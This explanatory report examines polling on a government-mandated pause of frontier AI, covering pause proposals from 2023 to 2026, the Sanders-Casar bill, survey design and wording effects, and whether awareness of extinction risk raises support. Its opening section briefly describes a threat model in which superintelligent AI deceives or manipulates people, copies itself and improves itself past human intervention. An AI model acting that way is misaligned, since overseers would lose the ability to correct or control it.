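# Public support for a government-mandated pause on frontier AI, and how it relates to awareness of extinction risk

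## The pause proposals, and the argument that awareness builds support for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the effort to build stronger ones. A government-mandated pause would halt that effort by law for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, AI company employees and, more recently, members of the US Congress have proposed limits of this kind, and pollsters have asked the public about them. Many supporters want a pause because they think AI could cause human extinction. Some of them also believe the public would back a pause more strongly if more people knew of that danger.

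The pause proposals mainly address the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how people might lose control of such a system. It could deceive or manipulate them, copy itself, or improve itself past the point where anyone could intervene, while pursuing objectives its makers never wanted. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, in this way or another, though sources often include permanent loss of human control. Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Roussel and colleagues put the typical median forecast of outright extinction at around 5 per cent, and they cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between two-fifths and a half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale.

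### Four public statements, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It called for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. The signatories asked laboratories to pause voluntarily, and governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not act quickly. Poll respondents who support "the six-month pause" may therefore have in mind either a voluntary pause by companies or a government order.

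Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers. The statement contains no call for a pause or any other policy. Someone can agree with it and still want development to continue at full speed with more money for safety research, which was roughly the position of some of the signatories.

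In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the AI Safety Newsletter reported had drawn over 50,000 signatures. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, it named no period. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly agreed. That makes it a conditional pause, a halt that lasts until a stated condition is met. It would also stop less than the 2023 letter, since a company could go on training better models so long as it was not building superintelligence. Where one ends and the other begins is a hard question that the statement does not settle. The demand for public agreement is also unusual because it gives public opinion a formal place in the decision.

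More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", of 28 July 2026. *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) reports that they urged the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out by AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as having the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause. The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. It would require little of them immediately, which makes their endorsements easier to understand.

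### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the proposal closest to a full mandated pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a temporary pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The United States would also pursue international agreements to stop superintelligence worldwide.

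The two lawmakers unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

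Two features of the bill matter when interpreting polls about it. First, the pause would end when the regulator is ready, whereas the October 2025 statement would keep its prohibition until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. An efficient government could, in principle, lift the pause within months. Second, the definition of what the bill would permanently ban differs between its summary and its text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The text of 23 September, as Stan reports it, covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording would therefore have banned a machine that only matched human performance. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of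 humanity, regardless of how it compares with people on other tasks.

The bill has not become law and shows no sign of advancing. Stan wrote that the lawmakers had introduced it, though Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that it did not yet have a number. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave it "long odds" in the then Republican-controlled Congress. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reported that, after the November midterm elections, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and that he looked forward to working with colleagues on legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

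### The case for a pause, and the objections

Supporters of a pause argue that companies are building systems they admit they do not fully understand and may not be able to control, and that a mistake on this scale could be irreversible. Some people in the industry agree, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity. He told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The sponsors want a law because they do not trust companies' promises. In their announcement, they said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but that none had taken meaningful steps to honour this.

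The most common objection is that if the United States stops and China does not, the United States will give up its lead without making the world safer. President Trump put the point bluntly in the week of the bill's release, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Critics also say that a pause would delay benefits in medicine, science and the economy. Casar replies that the bill leaves most AI alone. A pause would also be hard to enforce, because governments have no established way to check that a rival has stopped. Some people reject the premise. Axios notes the view that talk of doom is advertising for the AI industry, and that society should attend to the harms AI does on a human scale.

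Roussel and colleagues try to answer the objection about China with game theory. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which ran the campaigns of March 2023 and October 2025.) In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning the race safely is worth 1. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both states by an amount C, which can be greater than 1. When C is low, both states race. When C is high enough, each does better to pause whatever the other does. At values in between, there are cases where both would pause if each trusted the other, and cases where the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up. Whether the China objection holds therefore depends on how bad each government believes a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they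 argue that it is growing, based partly on polls that show a worried public.

### How to read a poll

That evidence is only as reliable as the polls it comes from, and a few basic points about surveys apply to nearly all the evidence on public support for a pause.

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection; a pollster might draw home addresses at random from a postal list. This is slow and expensive, so many polls about AI instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for small payments. Panel members may differ from everyone else in ways relevant to the subject. For example, they probably know more about AI than people who rarely use a computer.

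Pollsters correct for some of this by weighting. If graduates make up 60 per cent of a sample but 40 per cent of the population, each graduate's answer gets a weight of two-thirds and everyone else's a weight of one and a half. Weighting works only for characteristics the pollster has measured, usually age, sex, education, race and past vote, so it doesn't correct for an interest in technology that the pollster didn't ask about.

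The margin of error says how far a result is likely to stray from the truth through the luck of the draw alone. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for a sample of 1,000 people who split evenly, and a little over 5 points for a sample of 300 with a result of 34 per cent. The formula assumes random selection, so it is a rough guide at best for an opt-in panel. It also leaves out errors from badly worded questions or careless answers, which can easily be larger than 5 points.

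Showing causation is harder still. Suppose 40 per cent of a group back a pause, researchers show the group a film about extinction risk, and 52 per cent back a pause afterwards. The film may have persuaded people, but some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly (a demand effect), and others may have thought harder about the question the second time. If weeks passed between the two surveys, events in the news could also have caused the rise.

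An experiment with a control group avoids most of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to watch either the film about extinction or a film about something else, then compare the two groups. The groups should then be alike in everything except the film, and the same news reaches both. People who have just watched a film about extinction can still guess what the survey is for, so that problem does not go away entirely. A single poll showing that people who fear AI favour a pause more than others do is weaker evidence than either design, because the fear may cause the support, or a general distrust of technology companies may cause both.

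### The argument from awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit organisation, has surveyed American awareness of extinction risk from AI since December 2022. It asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years, and counts anyone who names AI as aware. In its most recent survey, of 300 people on the opt-in panel Prolific, 34 per cent did. The group holds that higher awareness makes regulation significantly more likely, in the United States or worldwide. It also reports that aware people often support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause. Together, these claims amount to an argument for telling more people about the danger in order to make a mandated pause more likely, and that argument needs four premises.

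1. Few people link AI with human extinction, and campaigners can bring more of them to do so.
2. People who make the link back a pause more than others do, and they back it because they make the link.
3. What they back is a mandated pause and not something milder.
4. Their support is firm enough to move governments.

All four have to hold. If most people already thought of extinction when they thought about AI, campaigners would gain little by telling them about it.

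The argument depends largely on awareness causing support, so a poll that finds a large majority for a pause does not by itself support it, and might even count against it. If most of those in favour have never connected AI with extinction, they must have other reasons, such as jobs, children or dislike of the companies, and a campaign about extinction could be irrelevant. The Observatory's own summary leaves this possibility open, since it adds that "even part of those who are unaware" often support such measures. Only experiments can give a good estimate of how much awareness increases support.

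People who fear superintelligence disagree about policy, so they should not all be counted as supporters of a halt imposed by law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, telling Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. A member of the public who has just heard of the problem might also stop short of a mandated pause and prefer safety tests, a treaty with China, or the kind of preparation that the July 2026 letter asked for.

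The last premise is about politics rather than survey answers. Answering a poll takes little effort, and a person may sincerely favour a pause without ever letting it affect their vote. In his emergency speech to the Senate, Sanders said Congress must start listening to the American people, and the "unmistakable message" he cited was the success of ballot measures restricting data centres. Unlike poll answers, these were actual votes, but they were about local construction. Someone can oppose a nearby data centre without having any view on whether AI will cause human extinction.

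## What people are asked to support: slowing, pausing or banning

Headlines about public support for "a pause" often cover polls that asked about quite different policies. These policies differ in who acts, what has to stop, how long the halt lasts and what ends it. A company can choose to hold back a model, a government can require it to, or several governments can require it by treaty. The halt might apply to the release of new products, to the training of any model stronger than today's, or only to superintelligence. It might last six months, until developers meet some condition, or forever.

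These policies would have different effects. Under a law that required safety tests before release, a company could go on training stronger models while it waited for permission to release the last one. A six-month pause would end on schedule even if nobody had learned anything. A pause that ended only when someone had proved the technology safe could last anywhere from a few months to a century.

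### "Too fast"

The most widely reported questions do not mention a policy. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Their panel was recruited by random sampling, which makes the results more trustworthy than those of most polls on this subject. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that majorities in both parties chose "too fast", with a much higher share among Democrats (76 per cent) than Republicans (54 per cent).

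Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 63 per cent, from a survey in February. In Pew's survey 16 per cent were not sure, while almost nobody was undecided in AP-NORC's. The extra undecided people seem to have come from the "about right" and "too slow" groups, which made up only 19 and 2 per cent of Pew's respondents. The "too fast" group therefore seems fairly firm in its view, though two surveys seven months apart cannot prove it.

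It is much less clear what these people want done. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a law, more careful companies, or more time to learn the new tools. An Ipsos poll from March 2026 points to the last of these. In it, 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76 per cent felt that people need to keep up with its advance, according to *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a polling memo from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42 per cent of the sample wanted AI to slow down but also felt that people need to keep up with it.

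The AP-NORC poll also found that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important that the US government keep AI under human control. A pause is one way to pursue that goal, but someone who opposes any halt could support it through other means, such as safety tests and shutdown mechanisms.

### Slowing without stopping

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People who say AI is developing "too fast" therefore may not all support a pause.

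Polls on slowing down also differ over who should do it. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a survey in which 77 per cent wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23 per cent wanted them to build it quickly. The question was about how companies should behave, so a respondent could choose "slowly" and still oppose any new law. The two answers add up to 100 per cent, so the figures don't show how many people were unsure.

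The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, asked about the speed and regulation of AI development together. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, just before it published a call to prohibit superintelligence. According to Public Citizen's memo, 73 per cent favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development and only 5 per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Almost three-quarters also supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment.

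Drug regulators stop companies from selling untested drugs but generally let them keep inventing new ones. Regulating AI the same way would delay products but let laboratories keep working. In a January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, 73 per cent supported safety requirements for advanced models together with mandatory approval from a government board before deployment, according to Public Citizen. This government mandate would also hold back individual models without pausing development. That matters to people who worry that a system could escape control while still in the laboratory.

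### Halts that end on a condition

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports the answers to a more specific question. The polling company surveyed 1,509 American adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025, using a panel recruited partly at random, by post and text message, and partly through online targeting. It told them that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Of those who answered, 67 per cent favoured the idea (36 per cent strongly and 31 per cent somewhat), 16 per cent opposed it (5 per cent strongly), and 17 per cent were not sure.

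Verasight's title refers to "more powerful AI systems", which could mean any model better than the current ones, but respondents read about systems that outperform humans at most tasks. A pause on those systems, like the one in the October 2025 statement, would leave companies free to train better models below that level. Verasight did not say who would impose the pause. The condition for ending it is fairly easy to meet, since a legislature could meet it by passing a law.

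The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises a survey of 2,000 adults, best known for finding that 64 per cent opposed building superhuman AI, at least for now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks that figure down into 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34 per cent who thought developers should wait until they had shown it to be safe and controllable. The 64 per cent therefore combines supporters of a permanent ban with supporters of a conditional pause.

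The institute also asked about "expert-level" AI. Public Citizen reports that 17 per cent wanted it never developed and 40 per cent wanted a halt until someone had proved it safe and controllable, 57 per cent in all. Total opposition was only 7 points higher for superhuman AI, but the share who wanted a permanent ban was nearly twice as large, so people evidently do pay attention to what a halt would cover.

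Public Citizen also cites 64 per cent support in this survey for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. If everyone answered both this question and the one about slow development, at least 37 per cent of the sample backed both policies. Strictly speaking, the two policies conflict, but some respondents may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, and others probably chose whichever answer sounded cautious each time.

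The third proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it in September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 per cent supported the proposal and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 per cent among Republicans.

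The results came out about a week after Sanders and Casar announced the bill and two weeks before they released its text, so respondents could not have considered the 20-year prison terms or the threshold for which models the pause would cover. They also had to give a single answer on the temporary pause and the permanent ban, even if they supported only one. Sanders and Casar would end the pause once there was a working regulator with clear rules. That condition is close to Verasight's "stronger regulations" and much easier to meet than proof of safety.

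Support was 67 per cent in the Verasight poll and 68 per cent in the Data for Progress poll, but opposition was 9 points higher in the Data for Progress poll. Perhaps people who are unsure about a vague pause oppose it when asked about an actual bill. The difference could also come from surveying likely voters instead of all adults, or from a year of arguments about AI.

### How far support falls as the measure hardens

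Comparing polls by different firms is awkward, since everything changes at once. It is better to put several measures to the same people, as the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, did in its 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality and Sentience (AIMS). PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, lists these results:

- 71.0 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development
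- 69.1 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development
- 62.9 per cent supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans

Support fell by only 8 points between the mildest measure, regulation to slow AI, and the harshest, a ban on smarter-than-human AI. One might have expected a much steeper drop, since a ban is far more drastic. One explanation is that most of these people wanted strong action. Another is that they had a general wish to restrain AI and expressed it each time they were asked. Another result from the same survey gives some support to the second explanation. Only 49 per cent said that AI development was too fast, so at least 22 per cent of the sample must have backed regulation to slow AI without saying that it was going too fast.

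The AIMS figures date from the first year after ChatGPT's release, when few people had used an AI agent and no bill to ban superintelligence was before Congress. The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast has probably grown since then. Pew and AP-NORC put it at 63 and 64 per cent in 2026, although the three surveys used different samples and answer options.

The drop was larger in Britain, at 27 points. PauseAI cites a YouGov poll in which 87 per cent would back a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, while 60 per cent favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" models. The ban is stricter because it would restrict development rather than release.

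A treaty also attracts less support than the general goal of preventing rapid progress. According to PauseAI, 74 per cent of Britons wanted their government to stop superhuman AI from arriving quickly, and just over 60 per cent supported a treaty banning superintelligence globally. In an American poll by the AI Policy Institute, 70 per cent supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities (14 per cent opposed it), and 49 per cent supported an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI (20 per cent opposed it). The treaty questions differ from the others in both who would act and how severe the measure is, so it is hard to say which difference lowered support. PauseAI gives no dates for these polls, and as a campaign group it has an obvious interest in which results it lists.

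Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,141 Australians in January and February 2024. Two-thirds would support pausing AI development for six months so that regulators could catch up, and 86 per cent wanted a new government body to regulate AI. The pause question combined a time limit with a purpose, but six months might not be enough for regulators to catch up. In that case, some supporters would presumably want to extend the pause and others would want to end it.

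### Does "until proven safe" mean a short pause or a ban?

A ban on building superhuman AI until it is proven safe could be short or indefinite, depending on how hard the proof turns out to be. A pollster would record the same answer from a supporter who expects researchers to prove safety within two years, and so in effect wants a short pause, as from one who thinks proof is impossible and so wants a permanent ban. Many other supporters have probably never considered how long the proof would take and just want reassurance.

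The Future of Life Institute's survey helps a little, because it offered "never" as a separate answer. The 34 per cent who chose the condition instead of a permanent ban presumably accept that building superhuman AI could be right one day, but how long they would wait is unknown. The institute also asked what people expected to happen, and its fuller analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found that very few believed superhuman AI would never be developed. Since 30 per cent thought it never should be, most supporters of a permanent ban must expect somebody to build it anyway.

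These results also make the 68 per cent support for the Sanders and Casar proposal harder to interpret. When people could choose between "never" and "not until it is safe", only 30 per cent chose "never". A year later, more than twice as many backed a package that included a permanent ban on superintelligence. Opposition may have grown in the meantime, but many of those voters would probably have preferred a ban that lasted only until superintelligence was safe, if Data for Progress had offered that option.

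The best evidence on this comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It described a ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe, and asked voters to choose between the ban and an alternative. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, with 20 per cent unsure, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21, with 13 per cent unsure. If everyone answered both questions, at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation (42 per cent of all voters surveyed) did not choose it over mandatory standards.

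The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for the ban is more a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a call for prohibition. That is a fair reading, but the comparison slightly favored the standards, which included guardrails to prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons or from evading human control. A voter terrified of superintelligence could sensibly prefer rules that prevent the disaster to a ban that also gives up the benefits. Supporters of a pause dispute whether any such rules would work.

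Strict enough standards would amount to a pause. If the law required companies to show that a new model could not escape human control, and none could show it, then none could lawfully release the model, or perhaps even build it. In the same survey, 82 per cent of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 per cent disagreed. This is also a conditional pause, but nearly four times as many people supported it as chose the ban over standards. Part of the gap arises because this proposal covers only AI smarter than humans, while the ban covers everything beyond today's models. Another part probably arises because people readily agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative.

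The safest interpretation is that people who say "until proven safe" support a conditional pause: they want a guarantee of safety and have no firm view on how long that should take. Campaigners should not count them as supporters of a permanent ban, nor should anyone assume that a six-month pause would satisfy them.

### Which polls ask about a government mandate

For each of the main American polls, the table shows who would act, what would be slowed or stopped, and what would end the halt. All figures are percentages.

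| Poll | Sample | Who acts | What slows or stops | What ends it | For, against, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | 2,140 adults | Nobody named | Nothing; a view about speed | Nothing to end | 64 "too fast", 27 "about right", 8 "too slow" |
| Harris, 2025, in Axios | Not stated | Companies | The pace of development | No end given | 77, 23, none |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Not specified | Systems that outperform humans at most tasks | Stronger regulations | 67, 16, 17 |
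| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Not specified | Superhuman AI | Proof of safety (34) or never (30) | 64 for either; 36 gave other answers |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: ban or no regulation | 1,007 likely voters | Law implied | Systems more powerful than today's | Research proving safety | 63, 17, 20 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: ban or mandatory standards | 1,007 likely voters | Law implied | Systems more powerful than today's | Research proving safety | 21, 66, 13 |
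| Data for Progress, September 2026, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | Congress | Advanced AI, and superintelligence | A working regulator with rules; the ban on superintelligence is permanent | 68, 25, about 7 |

Of these, only the Data for Progress poll clearly asked about a pause imposed by the government through law, and it combined that pause with a permanent ban. The AI Policy Institute's ban must be a legal one, since the other options were mandatory standards and no regulation. Verasight and the Future of Life Institute did not specify who would act. Many of their respondents probably assumed the government would, but this is a guess.

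The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that measures awareness of extinction risk, has asked Americans about a government-mandated pause. PauseAI reports that support in the Observatory's surveys rose from 56 to 66 per cent. An item in the 2023 AIMS survey also named the government, but it was about regulation that slows development, not a pause.

Americans appear to prefer having the government in charge rather than the companies, though the evidence is indirect. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24, and required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. Support for working with other countries was weaker, with 55 per cent in favour of coordinating with allies on standards and 26 per cent opposed. These preferences don't imply trust in the politicians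 who would have to run a pause. Labow reports that 31 per cent of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that 39 per cent thought neither party could be trusted to handle it well.

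## How question wording and answer options change the result

In April 2023, the month after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, three organisations asked Americans about the six-month pause it proposed. YouGov, a commercial polling company, found 69 per cent in favour. Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, estimated 51 per cent. The Existential Risk Observatory found that 22 per cent said yes to a pause imposed by the government. Opinion can hardly have shifted enough within the month to explain these differences. Most of the variation must come from how the pollsters worded the question, which answers they offered and who took part.

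### Three surveys of one proposal

YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April. It told them that "More than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed an open letter" asking researchers to pause certain large-scale AI systems, and that the signatories feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 41 per cent strongly supported a pause, 28 per cent somewhat supported one, 13 per cent were opposed and 18 per cent didn't know. A respondent who had never thought about AI would have learned from the question that many experts wanted a pause and feared unspecified risks. The question gave no reason to oppose a pause and did not mention a law.

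*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes a poll of 2,444 adults that Rethink Priorities ran on 14 April. Elsey and Moss wanted the question to hint less at the expected answer, so they wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders". They also offered a neutral answer. They estimated that 51 per cent of Americans would support a pause and 25 per cent would oppose it, with 20 per cent neutral and 4 per cent unsure.

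The Existential Risk Observatory asked two questions about training systems more capable than GPT-4, and offered the answers yes, no and maybe. When it asked whether laboratories should pause for at least six months, 24 per cent said yes, 37 per cent maybe and 39 per cent no. When it asked whether the US government should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, 22 per cent said yes, 34 per cent maybe and 44 per cent no. Participants gave these answers before they saw media items about the danger. The sample was small. The Observatory reports 300 people, but it also lists seven media items with 50 participants each, which would make 350.

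### Which differences matter

YouGov suspected that its own wording had pushed people towards support, so it ran an experiment. Between 7 and 11 April YouGov polled another 1,000 people, all adult citizens, and randomly gave each of them one of three versions of the question:

- With no background at all, 57 per cent supported a pause and 22 per cent opposed it.
- With the original wording, about the 1,000 leaders and their fears, 61 per cent supported it and 19 per cent opposed it.
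- With the original wording plus the critics' case, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits", 60 per cent supported it and 20 per cent opposed it.

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among these versions, but the test was too small to show much more. Each version went to about 333 people, so each result has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, and a difference of up to 7 or 8 points between two versions could be due to chance. Naming the leaders and their fears might have added nothing to support, or about 10 points.

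Support under the original wording was also 8 points lower in the experiment than it had been a few days earlier, a bigger drop than sampling error would normally produce. The news had changed in between, and the second poll left out adults who were not citizens. The question order was also different. On 3 April people answered the pause question before YouGov asked them about human extinction. In the experiment they answered it after questions on nine possible causes of extinction, including AI. If thinking about extinction makes people want a pause, support should have risen. The drop is weak evidence against the argument that awareness builds support, because YouGov did not randomise the order. Concern about AI ending the human race was 46 per cent in both polls, which makes it less likely that support fell because the second sample was less worried about AI.

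Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain why they found less support than YouGov. That is plausible, but YouGov's experiment provides little evidence for it, since adding the critics' case lowered support by only 1 point. The neutral option doesn't explain the whole gap either, because it can draw people away from support but can't make them oppose a pause. Compared with YouGov's version that gave both sides, Rethink Priorities found 9 points less support, 4 points more people who took no side and 5 points more opposition.

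Differences between the samples probably account for some of the rest of the gap, because pollsters can get quite different answers to almost the same question. Monmouth University asked Americans in January 2023 whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55 per cent were in favour. Three months later, Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and estimated 70 per cent support. That difference is larger than the one between Rethink Priorities and YouGov on the pause. Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause than YouGov did but more support for regulation than Monmouth did, so its sample was not generally hostile to restricting AI.

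The Observatory's results are harder to explain. Its "maybe" option must have drawn many people who would have told YouGov that they "somewhat" supported a pause. But a middle option should also reduce the share who say no, and 39 per cent in the Observatory's poll opposed a pause by laboratories, three times the share opposed in YouGov's first poll. Naming the government made little difference, since the share saying yes differed by only 2 points between the Observatory's two questions.

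The remaining differences are in how the pause was described and who answered. Respondents asked about "some kinds of AI development" could imagine the kinds they dislike, while the Observatory's participants had to consider halting the successors to a particular product that some of them may have been using. The Observatory recruited from the opt-in panel Prolific and does not mention any weighting. Rethink Priorities also used Prolific, but it required people to pass two attention checks and adjusted the results for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. It also advertised the study only as a survey about current attitudes, so that people with a special interest in AI would not seek it out. None of these differences obviously explains a gap of nearly 30 points by itself, and with so many at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

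### The claim that support rose from 56 to 66 per cent

Campaigners often cite the Observatory's surveys as evidence that support for a mandated pause is growing. PauseAI says that support in the United States has risen from 56 to 66 per cent. The 56 per cent figure matches the Observatory's April 2023 survey only if "maybe" counts as support. In that survey, 22 per cent said yes, 34 per cent said maybe, and twice as many people said no as said yes. A majority would have favoured the pause only if more than four-fifths of those who said "maybe" were leaning towards yes.

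The 66 per cent almost certainly comes from the Observatory's survey of April 2024. PauseAI reports it together with a rise in awareness of extinction risk from 7 to 15 per cent, and *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory's latest update, gives 15 per cent for that month. Neither PauseAI nor the update divides the 66 per cent into yes and maybe, so it is not certain that "maybe" counted as support in 2024. It probably did, because if 66 per cent had said a plain yes, that share would have tripled from 22 per cent in a year, and the Observatory would surely have announced it.

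If the two figures count the same answers, the rise is a little larger than chance would usually produce. With 300 people in each survey, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. However, the rise is in the share of people on Prolific who did not reject a mandated pause, and it is unknown how many of them wanted one in 2024.

The Observatory has been more cautious than those who quote it. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, about its December 2025 survey, it wrote that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was "still unlikely". This suggests that the Observatory either did not believe two-thirds of Americans already wanted the government to halt frontier AI, or thought they wanted this for reasons other than extinction risk.

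### Acquiescence bias

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking. Pollsters call this acquiescence bias. It inflates support whenever a poll asks people to agree or disagree with a statement that favours a policy. Pollsters usually check for it by also asking about the opposite statement and seeing whether the answers are consistent.

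The Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults included supporting and opposing versions of a statement about slowing AI development. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the average responses on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.90 for "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 for the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support".

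On this scale a perfectly consistent person who gives the first statement a score of s gives its opposite 8 − s, so the two scores add up to 8. Now suppose everyone's tendency to agree adds an amount b to both answers. The sum becomes

(s + b) + (8 − s + b) = 8 + 2b.

The AIMS averages add up to 8.30, so the bias b is 0.15 points per statement. The corrected average for support is 4.75, still clearly above the midpoint of 4. Bullock and colleagues also correct for this bias in their own analysis by reversing the "oppose" item before averaging it with the others, so the bias in the two statements cancels out.

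A shift of 0.15 is small. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve with the spread that Bullock and colleagues report, the correction would lower the share on the favourable side of the scale from about 69 to 66 per cent. Acquiescence therefore seems to add a few percentage points to support on this question, rather than 20. This estimate assumes that the bias is equally strong for both statements and that people read them as exact opposites. People who missed the word "oppose" or clicked at random would also push the sum away from 8.

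The tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content could be stronger on other questions, and most surveys provide no way to tell. The three AIMS statements about bans all begin "I support", with no opposing statements for comparison. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, measures how far people agree that AI "requires regulation", again in one direction only. The same survey also has respondents rate AI on a scale from opportunity to risk, which is a better format because there is no statement to agree with.

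### Unformed opinions

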